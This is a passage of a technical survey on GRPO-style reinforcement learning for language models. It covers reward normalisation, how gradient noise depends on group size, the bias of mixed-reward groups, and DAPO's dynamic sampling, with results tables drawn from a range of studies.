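Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. This isn't necessarily harmful, because expected reward on the training prompts is only a proxy for how well the model does on new ones. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaled objective to $p$ itself, but they note that a sufficiently flexible policy would reach the same optimum under all of them, which is to solve every prompt. They compare the debate to the one over which loss function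 is best for a classifier. On this view, the weighting affects the course of training more than the final model. It can still change the final model when prompts compete for the same parameters or training stops early, and in practice at least one of these is usually the case.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the arcsine more favourably, as a variance-stabilising transform. The estimate $\hat p$ from $G$ responses has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The transformed estimate $2\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}$ has variance close to $1/G$ for any $p$ that is not too near 0 or 1. If progress is measured on the arcsine scale, a group of a given size therefore estimates it about equally precisely on most prompts.

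This explains where the function comes from but gives little reason to train on it. A developer who cares about hard prompts would not choose to also boost the easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to avoid this by multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1 - \hat p$. The large-group weight then becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at a success rate of 5% and 0.23 at 95%.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, justify the division as an adaptive step size. An optimiser can safely take long steps where the objective is nearly flat but needs short ones where it curves sharply. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The curvature is therefore small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, which is where the division lengthens the step.

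This yields a better guarantee on the speed of convergence than the same method has without the division. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct response per prompt, and no interference between prompts. It also needs the standard deviation of rewards within a prompt to average less than 0.4, which held for nearly all of a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. The assumption of no interference is harder to defend, because gradients from different prompts were almost perpendicular at the start of a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but became increasingly coupled as training went on. Curvature and reward variance had a modest correlation of 0.41 at the same point in training.

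### When rewards are nearly equal

All of these arguments concern 0/1 rewards, which limit how small the standard deviation can be when a group has both right and wrong answers. In such a group of eight, $\sigma$ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state this bound in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a study of recommender models.

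Continuous rewards have no such floor. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps differ by a factor of ten, but after the division both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the small gaps are only grader noise, the policy receives a full-sized update in a random direction. With two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

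Mean-centring alone has a built-in safeguard against this problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over several turns, derive it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,s_i\Big\| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r \mid x)},$$

where $C$ depends on the typical size of the scores. As the rewards become more alike, the largest possible update shrinks with them. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the square root on the right and leaves only $C$, so the limit no longer depends on whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 0.001.

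Wang, Gui and colleagues also sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The part of the gradient from rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the part from penalties on drift and entropy stayed flat and so made up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. They argue that this pushes agents toward stock reasoning that ignores the input, and they propose updating only on the prompts with the highest variance.

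Two training experiments support dropping the division when rewards are graded. In the study of open-ended tasks, replacing it with a fixed multiplier of 6 led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a training recipe for an open model, reports that the division gave a lone success in a group of 16 the same advantage, +3.75, whether it beat the other responses by a full point or by a partial credit of 0.1. Of two search-agent runs that differed only in whether they used the division, the one without it scored higher at every matched evaluation on held-out tasks, with scores of 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7.

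### One scale for the whole batch

A compromise is to centre each reward on its own group's mean and then divide every advantage by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Small gaps stay small relative to large ones, and no prompt gains weight over another. With an optimiser such as Adam, which already adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, this should behave much like leaving the division out, unless the spread of rewards changes quickly between batches. (Some versions differ in the baseline as well. The formula for batch-level normalisation in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also subtracts the mean of the whole batch, which gives easy and hard prompts the same baseline.)

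Li and colleagues compared group-level and batch-level scaling on a task in which models read a Reddit request for recommendations and wrote a list of 20 titles. Each position in the list earned its own reward, which in one version was the share of respondents who had named the title. Trouble seemed likely because dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a title named by one respondent in 40 the same advantage as a title named by all 40. One Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward did break down. After about 850 steps, its measured drift from the reference model had risen from 0.6 to 47.

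However, group-level scaling performed better on Qwen3.5-2B with an added control on list length. The table gives the percentage of respondents' titles that appeared in the model's list.

| Reward for a title | Group-level scaling | Batch-level scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly drawn respondent named it | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| 1 if any respondent named it | 22.53 | 21.84 |
| Share of respondents who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |

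The advantage of group-level scaling was about as large for the fractional reward as for the two 0/1 rewards, so the risk from amplification need not materialise. Group-level scaling did not always do better, however. With the reward in the first row, Li and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and dataset, mostly with one seed. Group-level scaling scored higher in six and batch-level scaling in four, with differences ranging from 1.21 points in favour of group-level scaling to 0.35 against it.

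### Dividing by response length is a separate choice

Dr. GRPO also replaces the division by each response's length with division by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. A developer can make this change with or without dropping the division by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* dropped the standard deviation but kept the division by length, because its agent's responses were 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long and the longest would otherwise have dominated the gradient.

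The right choice may depend on the starting model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), dividing by each response's length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not on a model of similar size that had already learned from a reasoning model's outputs. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied much more in length, so their weights did too. Its incorrect responses also tended to be longer than its correct ones.

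### Controlled comparisons on reasoning tasks

The best evidence for dividing by the group's standard deviation comes from Ge and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with $G = 8$, and kept the responses, baseline and optimiser the same across methods. The methods performed about the same for the first 100 steps. By step 300, accuracy on the training prompts was higher with division than without it, by about 3 points on easy prompts and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. Because accuracy was measured on the training prompts, these results show faster learning but are weak evidence about generalisation.

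Group-level scaling no longer did better when the model could already solve most of the training problems. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a set of MATH problems with three seeds, and group-level scaling, batch-level scaling and no scaling finished within one standard deviation of each other. With a harder training set, group-level scaling led on held-out competition problems, but that result comes from a single seed.

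*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports a small ablation on GSM8K with OLMo-2-0425-1B, using groups of eight, 80 training steps and two seeds. One variant divided by a constant instead of the response's length, and another, Dr. GRPO, also left out the standard deviation. A third removed the group baseline as well, and a fourth divided by the group's mean reward. The four variants' average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 0.018. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for one seed of standard GRPO. Hou notes that Dr. GRPO's lead is about the size of the variation between seeds, so the result does not show that either method is better.

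Larger projects have also found little difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, compared scaling by group, scaling by minibatch and no scaling, and found no significant effect on test scores or on the growth of response length. Mistral chose minibatch scaling to avoid the difficulty bias. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared group-level, batch-level and no scaling, and adopted batch-level scaling as theoretically sound and "marginally better".

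With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation should make only a small difference. At $G = 8$, a gain in success rate gets only about a third more weight at a success rate of 5% than at 50%, and Adam cancels most of any change in overall scale. The 7-point gap that Ge and colleagues found on hard prompts is larger than this would suggest, and it would be more convincing if it held up on unseen problems across several seeds. The case for avoiding the division is stronger when rewards are graded or noisy, because a group's standard deviation can then be small for reasons unrelated to the prompt's difficulty.

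## How gradient error depends on group size

### The group gradient as a U-statistic

The pairwise form of the update lets us calculate how noisy the gradient is at each group size. Zhou and colleagues identify the gradient as a U-statistic, the average of a symmetric function over every pair (or triple, or larger subset) in a sample. The sample variance is one example, because averaging $\tfrac12(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all pairs gives the usual formula with $G-1$ in the denominator. The leave-one-out gradient for one prompt averages $\tfrac12(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$ in the same way, so it is the sample covariance between score and reward.

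Hoeffding, who introduced U-statistics in 1948, showed how to split their error into uncorrelated parts. Write $A_i = r_i - V(x)$ for the true advantage of response $i$. Its leave-one-out advantage is $A_i$ minus the average of the other responses' true advantages, and the gradient becomes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\, s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} A_j\, s_i .$$

The first sum is the estimate that a perfect prompt-level baseline would give. The second is the error from estimating the baseline. Each of its terms multiplies one response's score function by the difference between another response's reward and the expected reward, so the second sum averages to zero. It is also uncorrelated with the first sum, so their expected squared errors add.

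This applies to the first gradient step, without division by length or standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues show that with division by the standard deviation, the gradient approaches a U-statistic only as the group grows.

### Three sources of noise

A training batch also contains a random selection of prompts. For $P$ prompts with $G$ responses each, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)} .$$

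The constant $c_1$ measures prompt noise, which arises because different prompts have different true gradients and a batch includes only some of them. Sampling more responses per prompt does not reduce it. The constant $c_2$ measures response noise, which comes from the particular responses sampled from the policy and would remain even if the developer knew every prompt's success rate exactly. The constant $c_3$ measures baseline noise. Zhou and colleagues give its rate as $1/(PG^2)$, which is nearly the same for large groups.

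The second and third constants are closely related. For a single prompt with true gradient $g_x$, they are

$$c_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 A^2\big] - \|g_x\|^2, \qquad c_3 = \mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\, \operatorname{Var}(r) + \|g_x\|^2 .$$

If the size of a response's score is unrelated to its reward, the first terms are equal. The $\|g_x\|^2$ terms matter little when one response's gradient is mostly noise, as it should be in a large model. Then $c_2 \approx c_3$, and response noise and baseline noise together come to

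$$\frac{c_2}{PG}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{G-1}\Big) = \frac{c_2}{PG}\cdot\frac{G}{G-1} = \frac{c_2}{P(G-1)} .$$

Estimating the baseline from the group loses as much information as discarding one response per group, so eight responses with a group baseline are as informative as seven with a perfect one.

| Group size | Noise relative to a perfect baseline | Share a perfect baseline would remove |
|---|---|---|
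| 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 1.07 | 6.3% |
| 32 | 1.03 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 1.02 | 1.6% |

Once the group is no longer small, a better estimate of the prompt's success rate does little to reduce gradient noise, because most of the noise comes from which responses are sampled. Reducing that noise requires more responses, or a baseline that changes within the response as the chance of success rises and falls.

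The assumption about score size can fail. Suppose the policy solves a prompt a quarter of the time, and its incorrect responses are longer, with twice the average squared score of its correct ones. Baseline noise then adds 1.4 times as much to the multiplier, which becomes 2.4 at $G = 2$, 1.20 at $G = 8$, and only 1.05 at $G = 32$.

A group baseline can be worse than none. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of $p$, the noise without a baseline is $1/(1-p)$ times the noise with a perfect baseline, while a group baseline gives $G/(G-1)$ times that noise. The group baseline is therefore noisier than no baseline when $p$ is below $1/G$, which for groups of eight means prompts that the policy solves less than 12.5% of the time. The effect is small (about 9% more noise at a success rate of 5%), and on easier prompts the baseline reduces noise by much more than it adds here.

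### Measurements of the baseline's share

Zhou and colleagues measured the error on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, using three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the latter with worked examples in its prompt. The error was largest without a baseline in all three cases. A group baseline brought it close to that of a perfect baseline at $G = 8$ and made it almost indistinguishable from that at 32 and 64, much as the calculation predicts.

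A training experiment is consistent with this. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to allocate a sampling budget, compared three GRPO runs with 128 prompts per step. The first used 64 responses per prompt and the second used 256. The third sampled 256 responses to calculate the advantages but updated the policy on a random 64 of those responses. The third run's best validation score was about the same as the first's, and the second run beat both.

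The calculation predicts this null result, since a perfect baseline would remove only 1.6% of the noise at $G = 64$. Cheng and colleagues attribute the full run's success to broader exploration, which may be right, but the full run also averaged its gradient over four times as many responses, which cuts response noise to a quarter. The experiment rules out the baseline as the main reason for the success, but it doesn't separate the effect of broader exploration from that of lower response noise.

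### Larger groups or more prompts

If a developer can afford $N$ responses per step, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Substituting $P = N/G$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big).$$

Response noise no longer depends on $G$. Prompt noise grows with $G$, baseline noise shrinks, and the total is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Zhou and colleagues get $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ because they use the $1/G^2$ approximation.

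The table shows the size of the effect when $c_2 = c_3$, for two illustrative ratios of response noise to prompt noise. An error of 1 is the error that response noise alone would produce.

| Group size | Error when $c_2 = 49\,c_1$ | Error when $c_2 = 961\,c_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 2.32 | 1.08 |
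| 128 | 3.62 | 1.14 |
| Perfect baseline, 1 response per prompt | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The best group size is 8 in the middle column and 32 in the right-hand one. When response noise dominates, every size from 8 to 128 performs within about 8% of the best. Very small groups do worse because their baseline noise is large whatever the ratio.

The last row shows what a developer could gain with a baseline that needs no group. Prompt noise is then the only term that depends on $G$, so the best choice is one response to each of $N$ different prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves this for any baseline that depends only on the prompt. In its experiment, the gradient varied more with eight responses to each of $N/8$ prompts than with one response to each of $N$ prompts. Both conditions used baselines computed from eight separate responses per prompt, and the comparison did not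 count the compute needed to generate them. In the table, the combined gain from a perfect baseline and more prompts is 22% in the middle column and 6% in the right-hand column.

Wei and colleagues measured how group size affects the cosine between estimated and reference gradients, which is 1 when the two point the same way. With 4,096 responses in the batch, groups of 16 gave a cosine within 0.015 of that for the best group size, on both mathematics problems and simulated control tasks.

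A developer could also vary the group size from prompt to prompt. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives each prompt's contribution to the variance as a function of its number of responses. In the approximation above, that contribution is proportional to $p(1-p)/(G-1)$ when scores are about the same size for every prompt, and total noise is lowest when $G - 1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt with a 50% success rate should then get a little over twice as many responses as one with a 5% success rate. This allocation minimises noise in the gradient of the average success rate, which is a different goal from finding rare solutions to hard prompts.

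### The best sizes in training runs

Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The bound grows with the gradient's error, so the same group size minimises both. This size depends on the model and the data but not on the number of responses per step or the length of training. The proof assumes that the expected reward is smooth, that its gradient is zero only at an optimum, and that the supply of fresh prompts is endless.

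The prediction was tested by training with groups of 4 to 128 responses. The first test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per step and five runs for each group size. Training with groups of 32 gave the highest average test accuracy at steps 300, 400, 600 and 800, but not at step 200. Most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

The second test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with one run per cell. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

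| Responses per step | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | **78.2** | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | **78.2** | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | **77.6** |

The best group sizes were 64, 64 and 128. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shift to 128 reflects the limited number of training prompts. But the results vary too irregularly to identify an optimum. In the first row, groups of 4 beat groups of 8 by almost two points, which no version of the theory would predict. In the last row, all six sizes are within a point of one another. These results fit a broad, shallow optimum better than any particular group size.

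### Groups of two against groups of sixteen

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen while using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The error formula, in contrast, suggests that groups of two are a poor choice.

Their argument also starts from comparisons between correct and incorrect responses. They think that a group matters because it provides these comparisons, and that the accuracy of its average is secondary. One correct and one incorrect response are enough for a comparison, and a larger group only averages over more of them. They add that the gradient's variance depends on the total number of responses in the batch, so a developer can make up for smaller groups by including more prompts.

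That last step leaves out baseline noise. It treats the responses' contributions as independent, but each response in a pair serves as the other's baseline. The gradient estimate is unbiased for groups of two and groups of sixteen, as Wu and colleagues say, but at equal $N$ and with little prompt noise, groups of two give about 1.9 times the squared error.

Wu and colleagues trained three models for ten passes through about 7,500 problems. Each step used 512 responses, either two for each of 256 prompts or sixteen for each of 32 prompts. The runs with groups of two therefore made about an eighth as many updates, and the researchers raised the learning rate for those runs from $10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the paper's five mathematics benchmarks.

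| Model and training data | Before | G = 2 | G = 16 | Hours, G = 2 | Hours, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

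The 98.1% figure slightly overstates the effect of training with groups of two, because it includes what the models could already do. Measured as improvement over the starting model, groups of two achieved about 94% of the gain from groups of sixteen, which is still impressive with an eighth of the responses. Groups of sixteen did better in four of the five rows. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where the distilled model solved 56.4% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of sixteen and 46.8% after training with groups of two.

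These results don't show that a response in a group of two provides as much information as one in a group of sixteen. The runs with groups of two had far less information to learn from and finished only slightly behind, which suggests that the longer runs used most of their 1.2 million responses for small further gains. The higher learning rate may also have contributed. A run with groups of sixteen that stopped after 150,000 responses, with its own tuned learning rate, would distinguish between these explanations.

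The two conditions also weighted prompts differently. Every pair with unequal rewards has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it gives no extra weight to hard or easy prompts.

Wu and colleagues also show that eight visits to a hard problem with two attempts each are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit with sixteen attempts, provided that the policy doesn't get worse between visits. But their main experiment kept the number of visits equal rather than the total number of attempts, so each problem got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen.

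Other results in the paper are more favourable to small groups. In longer training on MATH, when the program replaced every pair whose rewards were equal, groups of two outperformed groups of sixteen in less time. A separate study varied group size without dividing by the standard deviation. All sizes followed a similar course, although training reward rose with the total number of responses.

### How the best size changes with compute

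Cheng and colleagues write the total number of responses in a run as $P \times G \times M$, where $M$ is the number of updates, and look for the best way to divide a given total among these three factors. Their experiments used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours, mostly to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used one training set of 6,000 easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and another of 5,000 hard problems, which it solved at most one time in sixteen. They tried group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

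With 32 prompts per step, small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. On the easy problems, the best group size rose with the budget to 512, and still larger groups brought no further gain. On the hard problems, the best size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 finished with a lower score than the best size. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to very large groups using many responses on problems the model still never solves, which leaves fewer updates for problems it can solve.

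On easy problems, larger groups mainly increased the share that the model solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once.

A smaller study, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), also found that the best group size depends on compute. It compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. The models learned most from a given number of distinct prompts when trained with groups of 32. When compute was held fixed instead, small groups did better on low budgets and large groups on high budgets.

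This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that the best group size does not depend on the budget. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) points out that a comparison of group sizes is fair only relative to the quantity it holds fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What changed as groups grew |
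|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Responses per step, number of steps | Fewer prompts per step |
| Wu and colleagues | Responses per step, passes through the data | Fewer prompts per step, more steps, more responses in total, lower learning rate |
| Cheng and colleagues, main sweep | Prompts per step, total responses | Larger batches, fewer steps, higher learning rate |

In the main sweep, going from groups of 8 to groups of 512 raised the batch from 256 responses to 16,384 and cut the number of updates by a factor of 64. The result is therefore mostly about when larger batches make up for fewer updates. Zhou and colleagues' formula is for a fixed batch, so it does not apply to that question.

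Cheng and colleagues also ran the comparison that the formula covers, with the batch fixed at sizes such as 8,192 responses. On the easy problems, more prompts worked better in short runs and larger groups worked better in long ones, so the best group size still depended on the budget. This is likely because the training set is finite. With groups of 8, a batch of 8,192 covers 1,024 problems, so training goes through all 6,000 in about six steps. With groups of 256, it takes about 188 steps. Long runs with small groups therefore repeat the same problems many more times, which Cheng and colleagues say leads to overfitting. On the hard problems, the best group size went up and down as runs got longer.

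On easy problems, changing the number of prompts per step moved the validation score by 1.9%, while changing the group size moved it by 9.2%. On hard problems the two effects were similar, at 2.2% for prompts per step and 3.1% for group size.

Cheng and colleagues also think interference plays a role, meaning that an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. After training on the easy set with groups of 8, the model almost never solved some problems that it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. With groups of 128 and the same compute, progress was more even across problems. For a single problem, however, their analysis suggests that more updates are better than larger groups.

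They also found that larger groups worked better at high compute when they replaced GRPO with PPO, clearly on the hard problems and more weakly on the easy ones. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, so a more accurate group average cannot explain the benefit with PPO.

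## Groups with identical rewards, and the bias in the groups that remain

### How often a group teaches nothing

A group teaches the policy nothing when all its rewards are equal. With 0/1 rewards, the probability that all $G$ responses are correct or all are incorrect is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
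| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The same figures apply to easy prompts, with the row for a success rate of 0.1 also covering 0.9. Larger groups help a lot at $p = 0.1$ but much less at $p = 0.01$, where even groups of 32 usually contain no correct response.

The gradient can still be nonzero when the advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that if the loss includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, that penalty remains.

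Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates in Big-Math and estimated that rewards are identical in 59% of groups of 4, 44% of groups of 8, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the logged attempts gave 43%. About 11% of the problems had the same result in all 64 attempts, and they assume that groups from these problems have identical rewards at any group size. This slightly overestimates the share of such groups, because a policy with a 1% success rate on a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

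The average success rate of a dataset is a poor guide to this share. If half the prompts have a success rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the average is 50%. At $G = 8$, the formula gives 0.8% for that average, but the true share is 66%.

The share of groups with identical rewards changes during training because success rates change. If a prompt's success rate rises from 5% to 50% to 95%, the share of its groups of eight with identical rewards falls from 66% to under 1%, then returns to 66%. If many prompts start out hard, the total share can therefore fall early in training and rise later as the policy learns to solve them. *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance's report on an open training system, found that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing during training. As that share grows, fewer prompts in each batch affect the update, which makes the gradient noisier.

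### The average of a mixed group

Groups with both correct and incorrect responses are not a random selection. On a hard prompt, most of the groups that drop out are all wrong, so the ones that remain had better luck than usual. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, work out the consequence. Given that a group is mixed, its average reward has the expected value

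$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G}.$$

This is above $p$ when $p < 0.5$, below it when $p > 0.5$, and equal to it at exactly 0.5.

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, about 43% of groups are all wrong and practically none are all correct. Nearly all the correct responses are therefore in the remaining 57% of groups, whose average reward is $0.1/0.57 \approx 0.176$. On average, these mixed groups overstate the prompt's success rate by about three quarters. Every mixed group overstates it here, because one correct response in eight already gives an average of 0.125. The error shrinks quickly as group size increases, with mixed groups averaging 0.123 at $G = 16$ and 0.104 at $G = 32$.

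A baseline that is too high makes the advantages too low. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones, so it learns too little from the hard prompts and exploits the easy ones too much.

They also looked for the effect in data by picking prompts for which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, had produced exactly one correct response in eight, and then measuring each prompt's success rate with 128 responses. If the group average usually overstated the success rate, most of these prompts should have had a rate below one in eight. Only 24 of 50 did on MATH, and 15 of 50 on DAPO-Math-17K. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes $p$ and averages over groups, whereas the test fixes the group's result and looks at the values of $p$ that could have produced it. But it doesn't support the idea that a prompt with one success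 in eight during training is usually harder than it seems.

### What the bias does to the gradient

The theorem is correct, but it does not imply the conclusion about learning. Yang and colleagues first presented the bias as a general property of the estimator. In the current version of their paper, they limit the claim to mixed groups, and they note in the proof that the average error is zero without this condition.

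The formulas in that proof also give separate results for correct and incorrect responses. The results below are for $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, with advantages centred but not divided by the standard deviation.

| Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Incorrect | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

A correct response on this prompt is almost never in an all-correct group, so counting only mixed groups hardly changes its average advantage. The drop from 0.900 to 0.788 comes from the own-reward factor of 7/8, which is the same for every prompt and so can't bias training against hard ones.

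The selection does affect incorrect responses. In mixed groups they receive −0.168 on average, a much larger penalty than they deserve. But an incorrect response has only a 52% chance of being in a mixed group. The rest of the time its advantage is zero, and the overall average is −0.088, again seven-eighths of the true value. (On easy prompts the roles are reversed, and correct responses in mixed groups get too much credit.)

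With 0/1 rewards, an error in the average advantages cannot even change the direction of a prompt's expected update. Let $a_+$ and $a_-$ be the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses over all groups. Scores average to zero over all responses, so the contribution of the correct ones, $p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{correct}]$, is the exact opposite of the contribution of the incorrect ones. It is also the true gradient $g$. On the first gradient step, without division by length, the average update is therefore

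$$a_+\, g - a_-\, g = (a_+ - a_-)\, g.$$

In the example, the multiplier is $0.788 + 0.088 = 0.875$, or seven-eighths, which is what centring gives at every success rate. Biased advantages can change how much one prompt counts relative to another, but this does not happen in ordinary GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

Yang and colleagues extend their result to standardised advantages, where the difference is larger. At $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, a correct response's advantage averages 2.09, compared with 3.00 if it were calculated from the true success rate and standard deviation. This reduces the weight of hard prompts only relative to the large-group version of GRPO, which gives them extra weight.

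Some later work does not draw these distinctions. ElFadeel, who proposes Adaptive Policy Optimization, lists a difficulty-dependent sampling bias as one of four systematic flaws in GRPO and accepts the claim without qualification.

### When replacing groups changes the weights

The zeros from discarded groups balance the excess penalty in mixed groups. Replacing the discarded groups may upset that balance, depending on where the replacements come from.

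If the program redraws the group for each prompt until it is mixed, every prompt contributes one mixed group, and its average update is divided by the probability of drawing a mixed group for that prompt. At $G = 8$, this multiplies the update by 1.01 for a success rate of 50%, 1.76 for 10% and 2.97 for 5%. Hard and easy prompts gain weight, and training no longer maximises the average success rate. For groups of two with centred advantages, the new objective is exactly proportional to the log-odds of success.

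If the program moves on to a new random prompt instead, the reweighting disappears. Hard prompts still have larger average updates when they enter the batch, but they enter it less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. The batch contains the same groups that would have affected the update under ordinary GRPO, so leaving out the zeros only changes what the program divides the sum by.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

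DAPO takes the second route, in a procedure called dynamic sampling:

1. The policy writes $G$ responses to each prompt in a new batch.
2. The program discards every group that is all correct or all incorrect, and puts the others in a buffer.
3. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the batch requires, it samples more prompts and repeats the process.
4. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the policy.

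If 44% of groups have identical rewards, filling a batch with 512 prompts whose groups have differing rewards requires sampling about 914 prompts. On the first gradient step, the update equals the one GRPO would make with all 914 prompts, multiplied by 1.8. Adam cancels most of that multiplier, so the expected benefit is lower noise from the larger batch. The number of prompts that contribute to the gradient also stays at 512 as more prompts become easy.

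*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter in dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. The batches do consist mostly of such prompts, but the discarded groups would have contributed nothing under GRPO either. Dynamic sampling therefore neither fixes nor worsens the lack of signal from very hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes sampling more responses for those prompts, which makes a group with mixed rewards more likely.

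The main evidence for dynamic sampling is a run with Qwen2.5-32B and groups of 16. DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time. The changes before dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, but DAPO tested only one order of additions, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. DAPO also reports that training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner despite the extra sampling, because it needed fewer steps. The extra prompts added little time in DAPO's system because the longest responses determine how long a sampling round takes.

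Other studies needed more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which presents a model for school mathematics, describes dynamic sampling as effective, but training required up to 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. The team saved mixed groups that didn't fit into one batch for the next. The policy had changed slightly by then, but correcting for that made little difference. Bay and Yearick's simulation, which resampled zero-variance groups, needed 3.5 times as many samples, mostly for very easy and very hard prompts. But performance on the hardest quarter of prompts improved faster than with GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

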